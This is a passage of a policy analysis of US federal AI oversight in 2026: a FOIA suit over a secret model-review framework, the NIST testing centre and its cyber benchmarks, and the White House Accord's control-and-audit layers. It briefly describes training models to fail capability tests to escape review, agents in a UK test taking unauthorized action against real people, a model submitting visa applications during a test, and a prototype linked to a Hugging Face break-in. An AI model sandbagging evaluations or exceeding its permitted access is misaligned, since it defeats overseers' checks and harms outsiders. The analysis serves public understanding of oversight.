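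The federal appeals court in Washington has also held that FOIA lets judges order an agency to give records to the person suing, but not to publish them. This would hardly matter here, because Protect Democracy would post the framework itself. Its suit does not rely on the duty to publish, and claims only that the agencies failed to speed up their work and to produce the records.

ONCD's own FOIA procedures were also new. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) had proposed them only on March 31, 2026. Some White House offices are exempt from FOIA because they only advise the President, so by proposing the rules ONCD effectively accepted that the act applies to it.

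### The case for secrecy

The White House has said little to defend its decision, and it did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information.

Developers who knew the tests could train their models to fail them, which is a strong argument for keeping the tests secret. Suppose that the NSA gives each model 200 known software flaws and treats it as covered if it writes working exploits for at least 100. If a model could exploit 120, a developer with the list could train it to fail on 25 of those. Its score would drop to 95 and it would escape review, though it could still exploit about 60 percent of similar flaws elsewhere.

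A test can also lose its value without any cheating. Once people discuss its tasks online, the answers end up in developers' training data, and later models score well because they have already seen the answers. Foreign intelligence services might also learn from the choice of tasks which attacks the NSA fears most or can't yet detect.

Companies also have secrets to protect. A developer that asks whether an unfinished model is covered reveals roughly how good the model is and when it might come out. That information is valuable to rivals, and to investors, because two leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. The June order includes a promise of confidentiality for this reason. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers who doubted the promise could refuse to take part, and officials would learn less about the models that worry them.

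Officials may also want to revise the framework quickly after each review without explaining every change. This is a weaker reason not to publish it. Agencies can revise published guidance quickly too, because general statements of policy do not have to go through notice and comment.

These arguments all apply to test content, company data and the results for particular models, but they give little reason to hide which office a developer should contact, how long a decision takes or how officials choose trusted partners. The order treats the classified tests and the framework separately, and a seven-page document probably doesn't contain many test questions.

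### The case for publication

The most serious danger of a secret procedure is that officials can favor friends and punish critics without anyone noticing. CDT's Samir Jain warned that an administration could use security "as a pretense to block or handicap a model" for political reasons, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could be weaponized against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported.

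The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this concern more plausible. Protect Democracy also cited reporting on President Trump's interest in corporate donations, but it gave no evidence that money had affected a review. Such evidence would have been hard to find because the criteria, participants and decisions were secret. Published criteria would let a rejected company point to another company in the same position that got a different answer, though they would not prevent favoritism.

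Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the administration's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach. The comparison is fair at least on openness, because Biden's Commerce Department published its proposed reporting rule in full.

Secrecy also makes it harder for legislatures and courts to correct a bad policy. Congress had to decide in the autumn whether to renew the legal protections behind GOLD EAGLE without knowing how the program worked. A court can't easily judge whether officials exceeded their powers if nobody can show it what they decided. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists a California state senator among those who filed statements supporting Protect Democracy's motion. The brief argues that state legislators were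 voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

Publishing the framework could also improve safety. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed analyses within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, but Protect Democracy noted that the people now working on better safeguards can't tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. If the framework were public, outside researchers could point out any such gap and avoid spending time on tests that the government already runs.

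Finally, secrecy can defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme, since officials can only test the models they receive. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the review.

### Publishing the procedure but not the tests

The government could publish the criteria and the procedure while keeping the tests secret. It has done something similar with software flaws. When the NSA discovers a flaw, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the manufacturer, who can then fix it, or keep it for espionage. The government at first kept most of this process secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued under FOIA in 2014 and obtained a redacted version of the policy. In November 2017 the first Trump administration published an unclassified charter, which names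 the participating agencies, lists what they must weigh and sets time limits for each step. The flaws and the individual decisions remain secret.

That process involves the same agency, similar information and much the same dispute. The important difference is that no company can profit from gaming the charter, whereas a developer might want to keep its model just below the threshold.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison on this point. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly sends mock attackers to test the guards at power plants. Its public regulations describe in general terms the kind of attack a plant must be able to repel, but the details, such as the attackers' numbers and weapons, are confidential. Everyone can therefore see what the test is for and how the system works, without attackers learning how strong a force they would need.

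Applied to the testing framework, the same division might look like this:

| Part of the scheme | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offices in charge, time limits, ways to contest a finding | Yes | They reveal nothing about the tests |
| Legal authority | Yes | Officials can state it without releasing their lawyers' advice |
| General description of the skills that make a model covered | Yes | Developers need it to plan, and the order already refers to cyber ability |
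| Numerical threshold | Probably not | It is of little use without the tasks, and could show what the NSA considers dangerous |
| Test tasks and tools | No | Developers could train to them |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Yes | Excluded companies could see why |
| Names of trusted partners | Only with their consent | They may be commercial secrets, and attackers could target the partners |
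| Results for a particular model | A summary, after release and repairs | Earlier publication could help attackers |

The general description would be the hardest part to write. David Sacks, the President's former adviser, understood the order to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported. That phrase reassures developers making small updates, but those near the threshold can't tell whether their models are covered. The order lets them ask the NSA for a ruling, and with a published time limit they would know how long to wait.

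If the leaks are accurate, the framework's definition is not much more precise. Publishing the framework would then mainly show how much discretion officials have kept. That might embarrass the White House, but FOIA does not exempt records because they are embarrassing.

A judge could achieve part of the same result by ordering the seven pages released with the sensitive passages blacked out. But Protect Democracy would have only the July 31 text. Officials could revise the framework the next day, and anyone who wanted the new version would have to file another request.

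## The federal center that tests AI models

When President Trump signed the June 2026 order, the Commerce Department already had an office that tested frontier models before release. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has had three names in three years and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

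### Three names

The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director the following February, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki. The institute drafted guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models, and tested some models itself. About 200 companies and other partners joined a consortium to support the "development and deployment of safe and trustworthy AI", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

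In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reported his department's complaint that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone, the department promised, according to the same article, that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

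The new mission shifted the center's focus to "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to security problems in foreign models. The center also took on work for American industry, including opposing burdensome foreign regulation. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center in March. Two were about increasing the use of American AI at home and abroad, and another was tracking competition with China. Neither the mission nor this list mentions loss of control.

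The center's third name probably comes from an executive order of late September 2026. The order, described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps the 2025 aims and replaces "AI" with "SI".

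The center's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026, though its mission changed less. In April the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

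### Access by agreement

The center gets unreleased models through agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. The center later renegotiated those agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions, and in May 2026 announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow tests before release, further assessments afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

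White House officials then told the center to take down the May announcement while they finished the June order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* in the Hindustan Times. Removing the announcement made it harder for the public to check who had signed agreements, though it didn't cancel them.

Developers have reason to cooperate, because government testers can find weaknesses that a company has missed. OpenAI credited its work with the center for insights into two new vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. But no statute lets the center demand a model, and as Transformer pointed out, neither developers nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to act on its advice. The June order didn't change this, because its review is voluntary too.

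The center's tests also seem to have had little influence on the export-control letter to Anthropic in June. Transformer reported that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

### How the center tested GLM-5.2

One of the center's most detailed public reports is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, and the center needed no agreement to test it because the weights are open. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers to avoid depending on Z.ai's service. They first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly.

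They then gave GLM-5.2 and several other models the same tests. The hardest test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the percentage of possible milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to running an attacker's code.

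The center published results for nine tests of capability. These four show the pattern:

| Test | What the score measures | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit milestones reached | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles solved | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Checks passed after rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
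| PUMaC 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | 95.5% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

GLM-5.2 almost matched the American models in mathematics, where every model scored close to 100 percent, but was far behind in hacking. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would have badly misjudged how dangerous each model could be.

To combine its tests into one scale, the center borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them:

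P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The center's software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 1). By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber skills alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to a Claude model about four months older.

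The center also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no malicious wording. Even a perfect score would have offered limited reassurance, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. In July the center and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. That assessment lists GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench instead of 21.4, probably because the setup had changed slightly. On the mathematics tests, scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the gap in hacking between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview.

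### What it publishes about American models

The American figures in the table come from a report about a Chinese model. For the capability tests, the center used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards off, because a filter that blocks a request also hides whether the model could have carried it out. The public can't get these versions, so the comparison gives some idea of what the center can learn through its special access.

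The center used to publish more about American models. In late 2024, it and the British institute published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude model and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before the models were released. Since the center was renamed in 2025, the assessments of particular models in NIST's news lists have been of Chinese systems, including several from DeepSeek.

In June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the new order. The center still released its GLM-5.2 report on July 17 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. Either officials made exceptions for Chinese models or the instruction was narrower than people told reporters.

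The center now publishes little about American models beyond comparison scores. The Associated Press's November statement that the center had stopped publishing its research is therefore close to the truth for those models, but it is too broad overall. The center issued the two July reports, and by mid-November NIST was also listing new guidance from the center on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation.

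More findings about American models reach the public through the British institute, UK AISI, than through the American center. According to Transformer, the safety documents for GPT‑5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the American center. The center may have found none, or may have reported them privately. UK AISI has also published an incident report on an embarrassing failure of its own, in which agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

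### The move toward the White House

On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which it didn't name. It cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes an earlier report by The Information that three senior officials from the center were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, so the unnamed office may be one of theirs.

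The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but its officials now answer to different people in practice. That change may have begun earlier, since a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months before, around April.

A White House official told The Information that the reasons for the move were poor coordination with Commerce and the need for the center's leaders to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. This is plausible, given how little the center's work counted in the June dispute with Anthropic. Some people told the Associated Press that closer contact with the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

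Critics fear that officials could politicize the center's work and soften its findings to please the technology industry. They worry that the White House could alter a test result without outsiders noticing, since results for American models mostly stay inside the government, though nobody in the report claimed that it had done so. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected to leaving model safety to executive discretion and secrecy, which he thought pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

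### Too few people

Congress gave the center $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A federal technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years, which brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overhead, that budget would cover 50 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

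Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press put the funding at eight times the center's, but seems to have left out the loan. Both figures imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

The center's full assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days from the model's release. A single team would have about 15 days per model to keep up with the recent pace of American releases, and the center also tests Chinese models. It can work faster by testing less. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after that model's release but covered only cyber skills, using one benchmark and one simulated company network.

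AI agents will make testing slower. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. To find out whether the agent did something dangerous along the way, testers have to examine every step.

More money would help with most of these problems. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center could use more funding because the experts it needs can earn much more at private companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the center in law, thought the center would eventually need about $100 million a year.

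### Too little independence

The White House could intervene over Burns's job and the May announcement because no law protected the center from it. A larger budget would not have kept him in the job or the announcement online.

Suppose the center tests ten models, two of them dangerous, and its staff correctly identify both. If officials suppress one of those findings and issue a clean report instead, the public sees nine clean reports and can't tell which one is false. This also hurts the eight developers with safe models, because a clean report is no longer strong evidence that a model is safe. Hiring more testers would make the original findings more accurate but would not stop officials from suppressing them.

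The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, is a good comparison for the center because it can't write safety rules or ban a product either. Its influence depends on people believing its findings. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that the board could criticize the department freely.

| | NTSB | CAISSI |
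|---|---|---|
| Existence | A statute creates it and lists its duties | No statute defines its duties |
| Leadership | Five members with five-year terms, confirmed by the Senate, at most three from one party | A director whom the White House can remove within days |
| Access to evidence | Can inspect wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas | Depends on developers' consent for unreleased models |
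| Publication | The law requires it to publish its accident reports | Officials can stop publication |
| Response to advice | The Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days | Nobody has to answer |
| Budget | Sends its request to Congress at the same time as to the White House | Has no such right |

Board members have less protection from dismissal than the law suggests. By law the President can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed one in May 2025. That month the Supreme Court let him keep members of two other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. The duty to publish and the power to get evidence may therefore be more dependable than the fixed terms.

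A testing body can publish its results without being a separate agency. The Associated Press compared the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results even though it is part of the Department of Transportation. That agency can buy the cars from a dealer, so a manufacturer can't refuse the test. CAISI can do much the same with models already on the market, but it has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model.

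The British institute also belongs to a government department and lacks regulatory powers, yet it publishes regularly. Commerce could do the same without Congress, for instance by promising to publish a summary of each American model's results within a month of release. But a later secretary could withdraw that promise as easily as officials stopped the reports in June. This is the main argument for the bills that would write the center's duties into law.

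## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Commerce Department's testing center can examine unreleased models only when developers share them. On September 29, 2026, the White House added a scheme in which developers check themselves. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

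### The four layers

Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
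2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company carries out repairs.

If an agent in training tries to log in to another company's server, the software in the first layer should block the attempt and alert someone. The internal team would test that alarm beforehand, perhaps by staging similar attempts, and the outside auditor would run its own tests. If the auditor found that the alarm failed one time in five, the board committee would have to make sure engineers repaired it.

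The Accord's controls begin during training, so they should cover a prototype that the company never plans to release, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The June 2026 order selects models only by their cyber ability and invites tests shortly before release. On paper, the Accord therefore covers more dangers and a longer part of a model's life than the order does.

Six executives signed the accord for their companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Five of the companies had joined the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House arranged in 2023.

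| Company | Signed the Accord | Joined the 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | July 2023 |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | July 2023 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | July 2023 |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | July 2023 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | No |

Later reports call Musk's company SpaceXAI or SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft joined in July 2023 but are missing from the Accord, although both develop AI models and rent out much of the computing power that other developers use.

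### What the text leaves undefined

The Accord's structure resembles the one Congress imposed on corporate accounting in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Jay Clayton, who oversees the administration's AI policy and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to financial regulation as a model. The Accord is only one page long, however, and leaves out much of what the 2002 law covers.

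| | Audits of public companies' accounts | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A federally supervised board writes the auditing standards | The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices |
| Auditor's independence | The law bars auditors from keeping a client's books and from most consulting work for it | The auditor must be "independent", which the text does not define |
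| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The text does not say |
| Publication | The auditor's opinion appears in the annual report | The companies do not promise to publish anything |
| Failure | Fines, and prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts | The text names no consequence |

The lack of a standard may matter most, because the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. A developer could set an alarm to go off after an agent has made 1,000 attempts to reach outside computers. If the alarm reliably does so, the auditor can report that it works, even though an agent might do serious damage in ten attempts. For the audit to be useful, the auditor would also have to judge whether 1,000 was a sensible number. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the text neither sets a single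 testing method nor provides for a common, government-appointed auditor.

Auditor independence is hard to achieve in such a small market. A firm that audits only frontier developers could have at most six clients under the Accord, so if a harsh report drove one away, the firm would lose a sixth of its potential market. The Accord has no equivalent of the Illinois ban on financial ties between developers and auditors.

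If audit results aren't published, outsiders can't tell a company that passed its audit from one that failed and did nothing about it. Full audit reports would describe weaknesses that attackers could use, which is a good reason to keep parts of them confidential. But a company could safely publish the auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the overall conclusion and the number of unresolved problems.

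The signatories left room for legislation, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Several bills in Congress would make audits mandatory. President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, though some industry leaders had asked for it in the preceding weeks.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

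On October 4 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Clayton, now the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

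Vance and Pete Hegseth are members too, and the charter lists David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Sacks is the former adviser who called the President before the canceled signing in May.

The announcement did not specify the task force's powers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether he would develop safety standards or review the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. No statute gives the task force authority over companies, but its leaders have powers in their own offices. Ferguson's are the most relevant because his agency can investigate and sue developers.

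The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. The White House has released few details, so most public information about the charter comes from the press. The *Hindustan Times* described a report to the President on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The task force can still recommend new rules, but including the last subject means the report will have to cover concerns raised by opponents of such rules. Press accounts don't mention a similar section on the consequences of too little regulation, although the section on risks could cover some of them.

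The task force also commissioned a second report, from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. As Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the council will evaluate risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning uses that can be either peaceful or harmful;
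- model control and accountability.

The third area is the most notable because the mission of the Commerce Department's testing center doesn't mention loss of control. The October 15 meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### When the 120 days began

The task force has 120 days to report, but news coverage doesn't make clear when that period starts. The report is due on February 1, 2027, if the period began with the announcement on October 4, or on February 12 if it began when the charter was adopted on October 15.

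The later date, February 12, has better support. The President's post of October 4 set no timeline, according to El Cronista. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), dated the same day, mentioned a 120-day limit and credited Reuters, but gave no starting date. Gold and Stan both wrote that the 120 days began when the charter was adopted. The charter would settle the question, but until someone can read it, the date remains an inference.

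By that count, 50 of the 120 days had passed by December 4. A late report would not put any company in breach, because the task force owes it only to the President. It is also unclear whether the report will be published.

### Reporting breaches

The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic model. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said the model submitted visa applications during a test. The episode prompted the task force's first official action. That week, its four leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated".

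Stan reported that Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a separate working group on the Accord.

The charter leaves open whether developers should have a duty to report incidents, although the leaders' warning suggests one. According to the *Hindustan Times*, the task force will examine whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. For now, the federal request covers more incidents than the state laws but has less force, because the task force can't fine a company that doesn't report. Unwanted visa applications, for example, would not count as a loss of control in New York or Illinois because they injured nobody, but the task force evidently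 wants to hear about such cases.

Michael will have to decide which events count, how quickly companies must report them and who may see the reports. The last decision is delicate because he works for the Pentagon, which buys AI models and is in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic might reasonably ask whether the Pentagon could use a report of its model's failures in that dispute. A written limit on how officials may use the reports would make companies more willing to send them.

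A short reporting deadline also helps little if the developer notices the problem late. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after the Hugging Face break-in began and told the public two days later. It would have met a 72-hour deadline that started at discovery, yet the government could have gone ten days without hearing about the break-in. Better monitoring, the first layer of the Accord, could have saved more time than any reporting deadline.

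### The order on the name

On the day of the Accord, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and similar documents, as far as the law permits. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. For now, the order gives the term an existing statute's definition of "artificial intelligence", which also covers many ordinary programs.

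Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advised companies that little would change immediately. The order imposes no duties on private parties, contains no penalties and changes no statutes. On October 8 the President wrote that the White House considers people "THE ENEMY" if they keep using the old term, but he didn't specify a penalty.

The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to send the President draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence". The draft must specify whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. If Congress replaced the old definition everywhere with one that covered only the most capable models, a law requiring agencies to disclose their use of AI might no longer apply to a simple program that ranks applications for benefits. A broader definition could extend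 existing laws to products they don't cover now.

It is unclear whether the adviser submitted the draft. No submission seems to have become public by December 4, but the order does not require publication, so he may have met the deadline privately. Only Congress could turn the draft into law.

### The December milestones

The Accord set no dates. On December 3, 65 days after the signing, members of the task force met the six companies and set the first dates. CNA and The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) carried the same Reuters report of the White House's statement, whose wording differs noticeably from step to step.

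| Due | Step | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" to this, in Reuters' paraphrase |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways | "Agreed", again in Reuters' paraphrase |
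| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The signatories "committed to" this, in the White House's words |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | The companies "will aim to" do this, in the White House's words |

The commitments are worded most weakly for the board committee that is supposed to hold everyone else in the company to account. A company that has no minimum standards on February 1 will have broken a commitment, but one whose board committee has not met by then can say that it tried.

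The order is also awkward, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The auditor could usefully spend January studying the company's systems and criticizing the draft standards. But if the board committee meets on time, it will probably have no audit results to read, because nobody can test in January whether a company follows standards that it finishes on January 31.

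Semafor thought the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The dates make some of the promises easier to check, such as whether a company has an auditor on January 1. But the last milestone comes shortly before the task force's own report, which leaves the task force 12 days to find out what the companies did if the report is due on February 12, or one day if it is due on February 1.

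### The FTC investigation

The administration's alternative to new rules is to enforce existing law. In September, President Trump wrote that the government would be "looking for BAD" with the existing criminal and civil justice system, MeriTalk reported. For example, the FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in 2026 under its general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Because the commission is applying a ban that long predates AI, the investigation creates no new safety standard.

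If a company refuses to hand over documents or testify, the commission can ask a court to make it comply. After the investigation, the commissioners vote on whether to bring a case. Many cases end in a settlement called a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years and can require outside assessments of the company's practices. The commission often can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but breaking a consent order can cost more than $50,000 for each violation.

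The commission could also give the Accord some legal force indirectly. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, that would be a fairly ordinary case of deception. After the signing, Zuckerberg wrote that the audits and reviews "should give people more confidence" in the technology. Statements like this make it easier to argue that the promises matter to customers. It would be much harder to bring a case over a promise that a company "will aim to" keep.

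The commission can demand a company's unpublished audit reports, including any warnings that managers ignored. This power helps investigators, but it also gives companies a reason to ask auditors for reassuring language, or to run the audit through their lawyers and claim the results are privileged.

Ferguson has a conflict of interest because he leads the agency that is investigating AI companies and helps lead a task force that depends on their cooperation. A company under investigation might agree to more voluntary measures in the hope of gentler treatment, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it got any. He could reduce the problem by leaving the working group's contacts with those companies to Clayton and Cairncross.

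Voluntary promises can also gain legal weight through private lawsuits. Arnold & Porter warned that such commitments can shape what courts expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. In a negligence case, someone harmed by a model could point out that six leading developers had promised outside audits and that the defendant had none. A defendant that did hire an auditor could cite the same promises in its defense, even if the audit was superficial.

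### Speed, expertise and the missing sanctions

Self-policing is faster. If the companies keep to the December dates, they will have auditors 93 days after signing the Accord, whereas the Commerce Department took 317 days just to propose its reporting rule.

Developers also know more than the government about how their models fail. They have the unreleased models, records of what those models did and the engineers who can fix them. They can change a control within days of finding a new problem, whereas an agency might need a year or more to amend a regulation. Even under a strict law, company staff would have to do most of the daily monitoring.

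The case against self-policing is mainly about incentives. Suppose an auditor finds a serious weakness just before a release. Repairing it would take three weeks and cost the developer $500 million in lost sales. The developer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the weakness will cause an incident costing it $5 billion:

0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million

Going ahead with the release costs the developer $400 million less than delaying it. The calculation leaves out most of the harm to other people, which the developer may never have to pay for. The delay is even less attractive if a rival would use the three weeks to win customers.

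A small fine would hardly change this. The highest penalty in the state frontier laws is $3 million per violation, less than 1 percent of the difference. An official who could delay the release or large damages in court could change the decision, but the Accord provides for neither. Its main protection is the board committee, whose members have a legal duty to look after the company and may worry about their own reputations.

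The companies would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to hold back models that fail an audit, because they are competitors and would be delaying products jointly. A voluntary accord cannot exempt them from that law. They can safely share testing methods, which is probably why the text refers to standards and best practices.

### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

The eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023 provide some evidence of how such companies treat promises like these. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights against theft and to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models.

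Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

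These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they probably understate what companies did. A developer may guard its weights well but say little about how, because the details would help thieves. A company that scored zero on a promise may therefore have kept it, but two years after the company made the promise, the public had no way to check.

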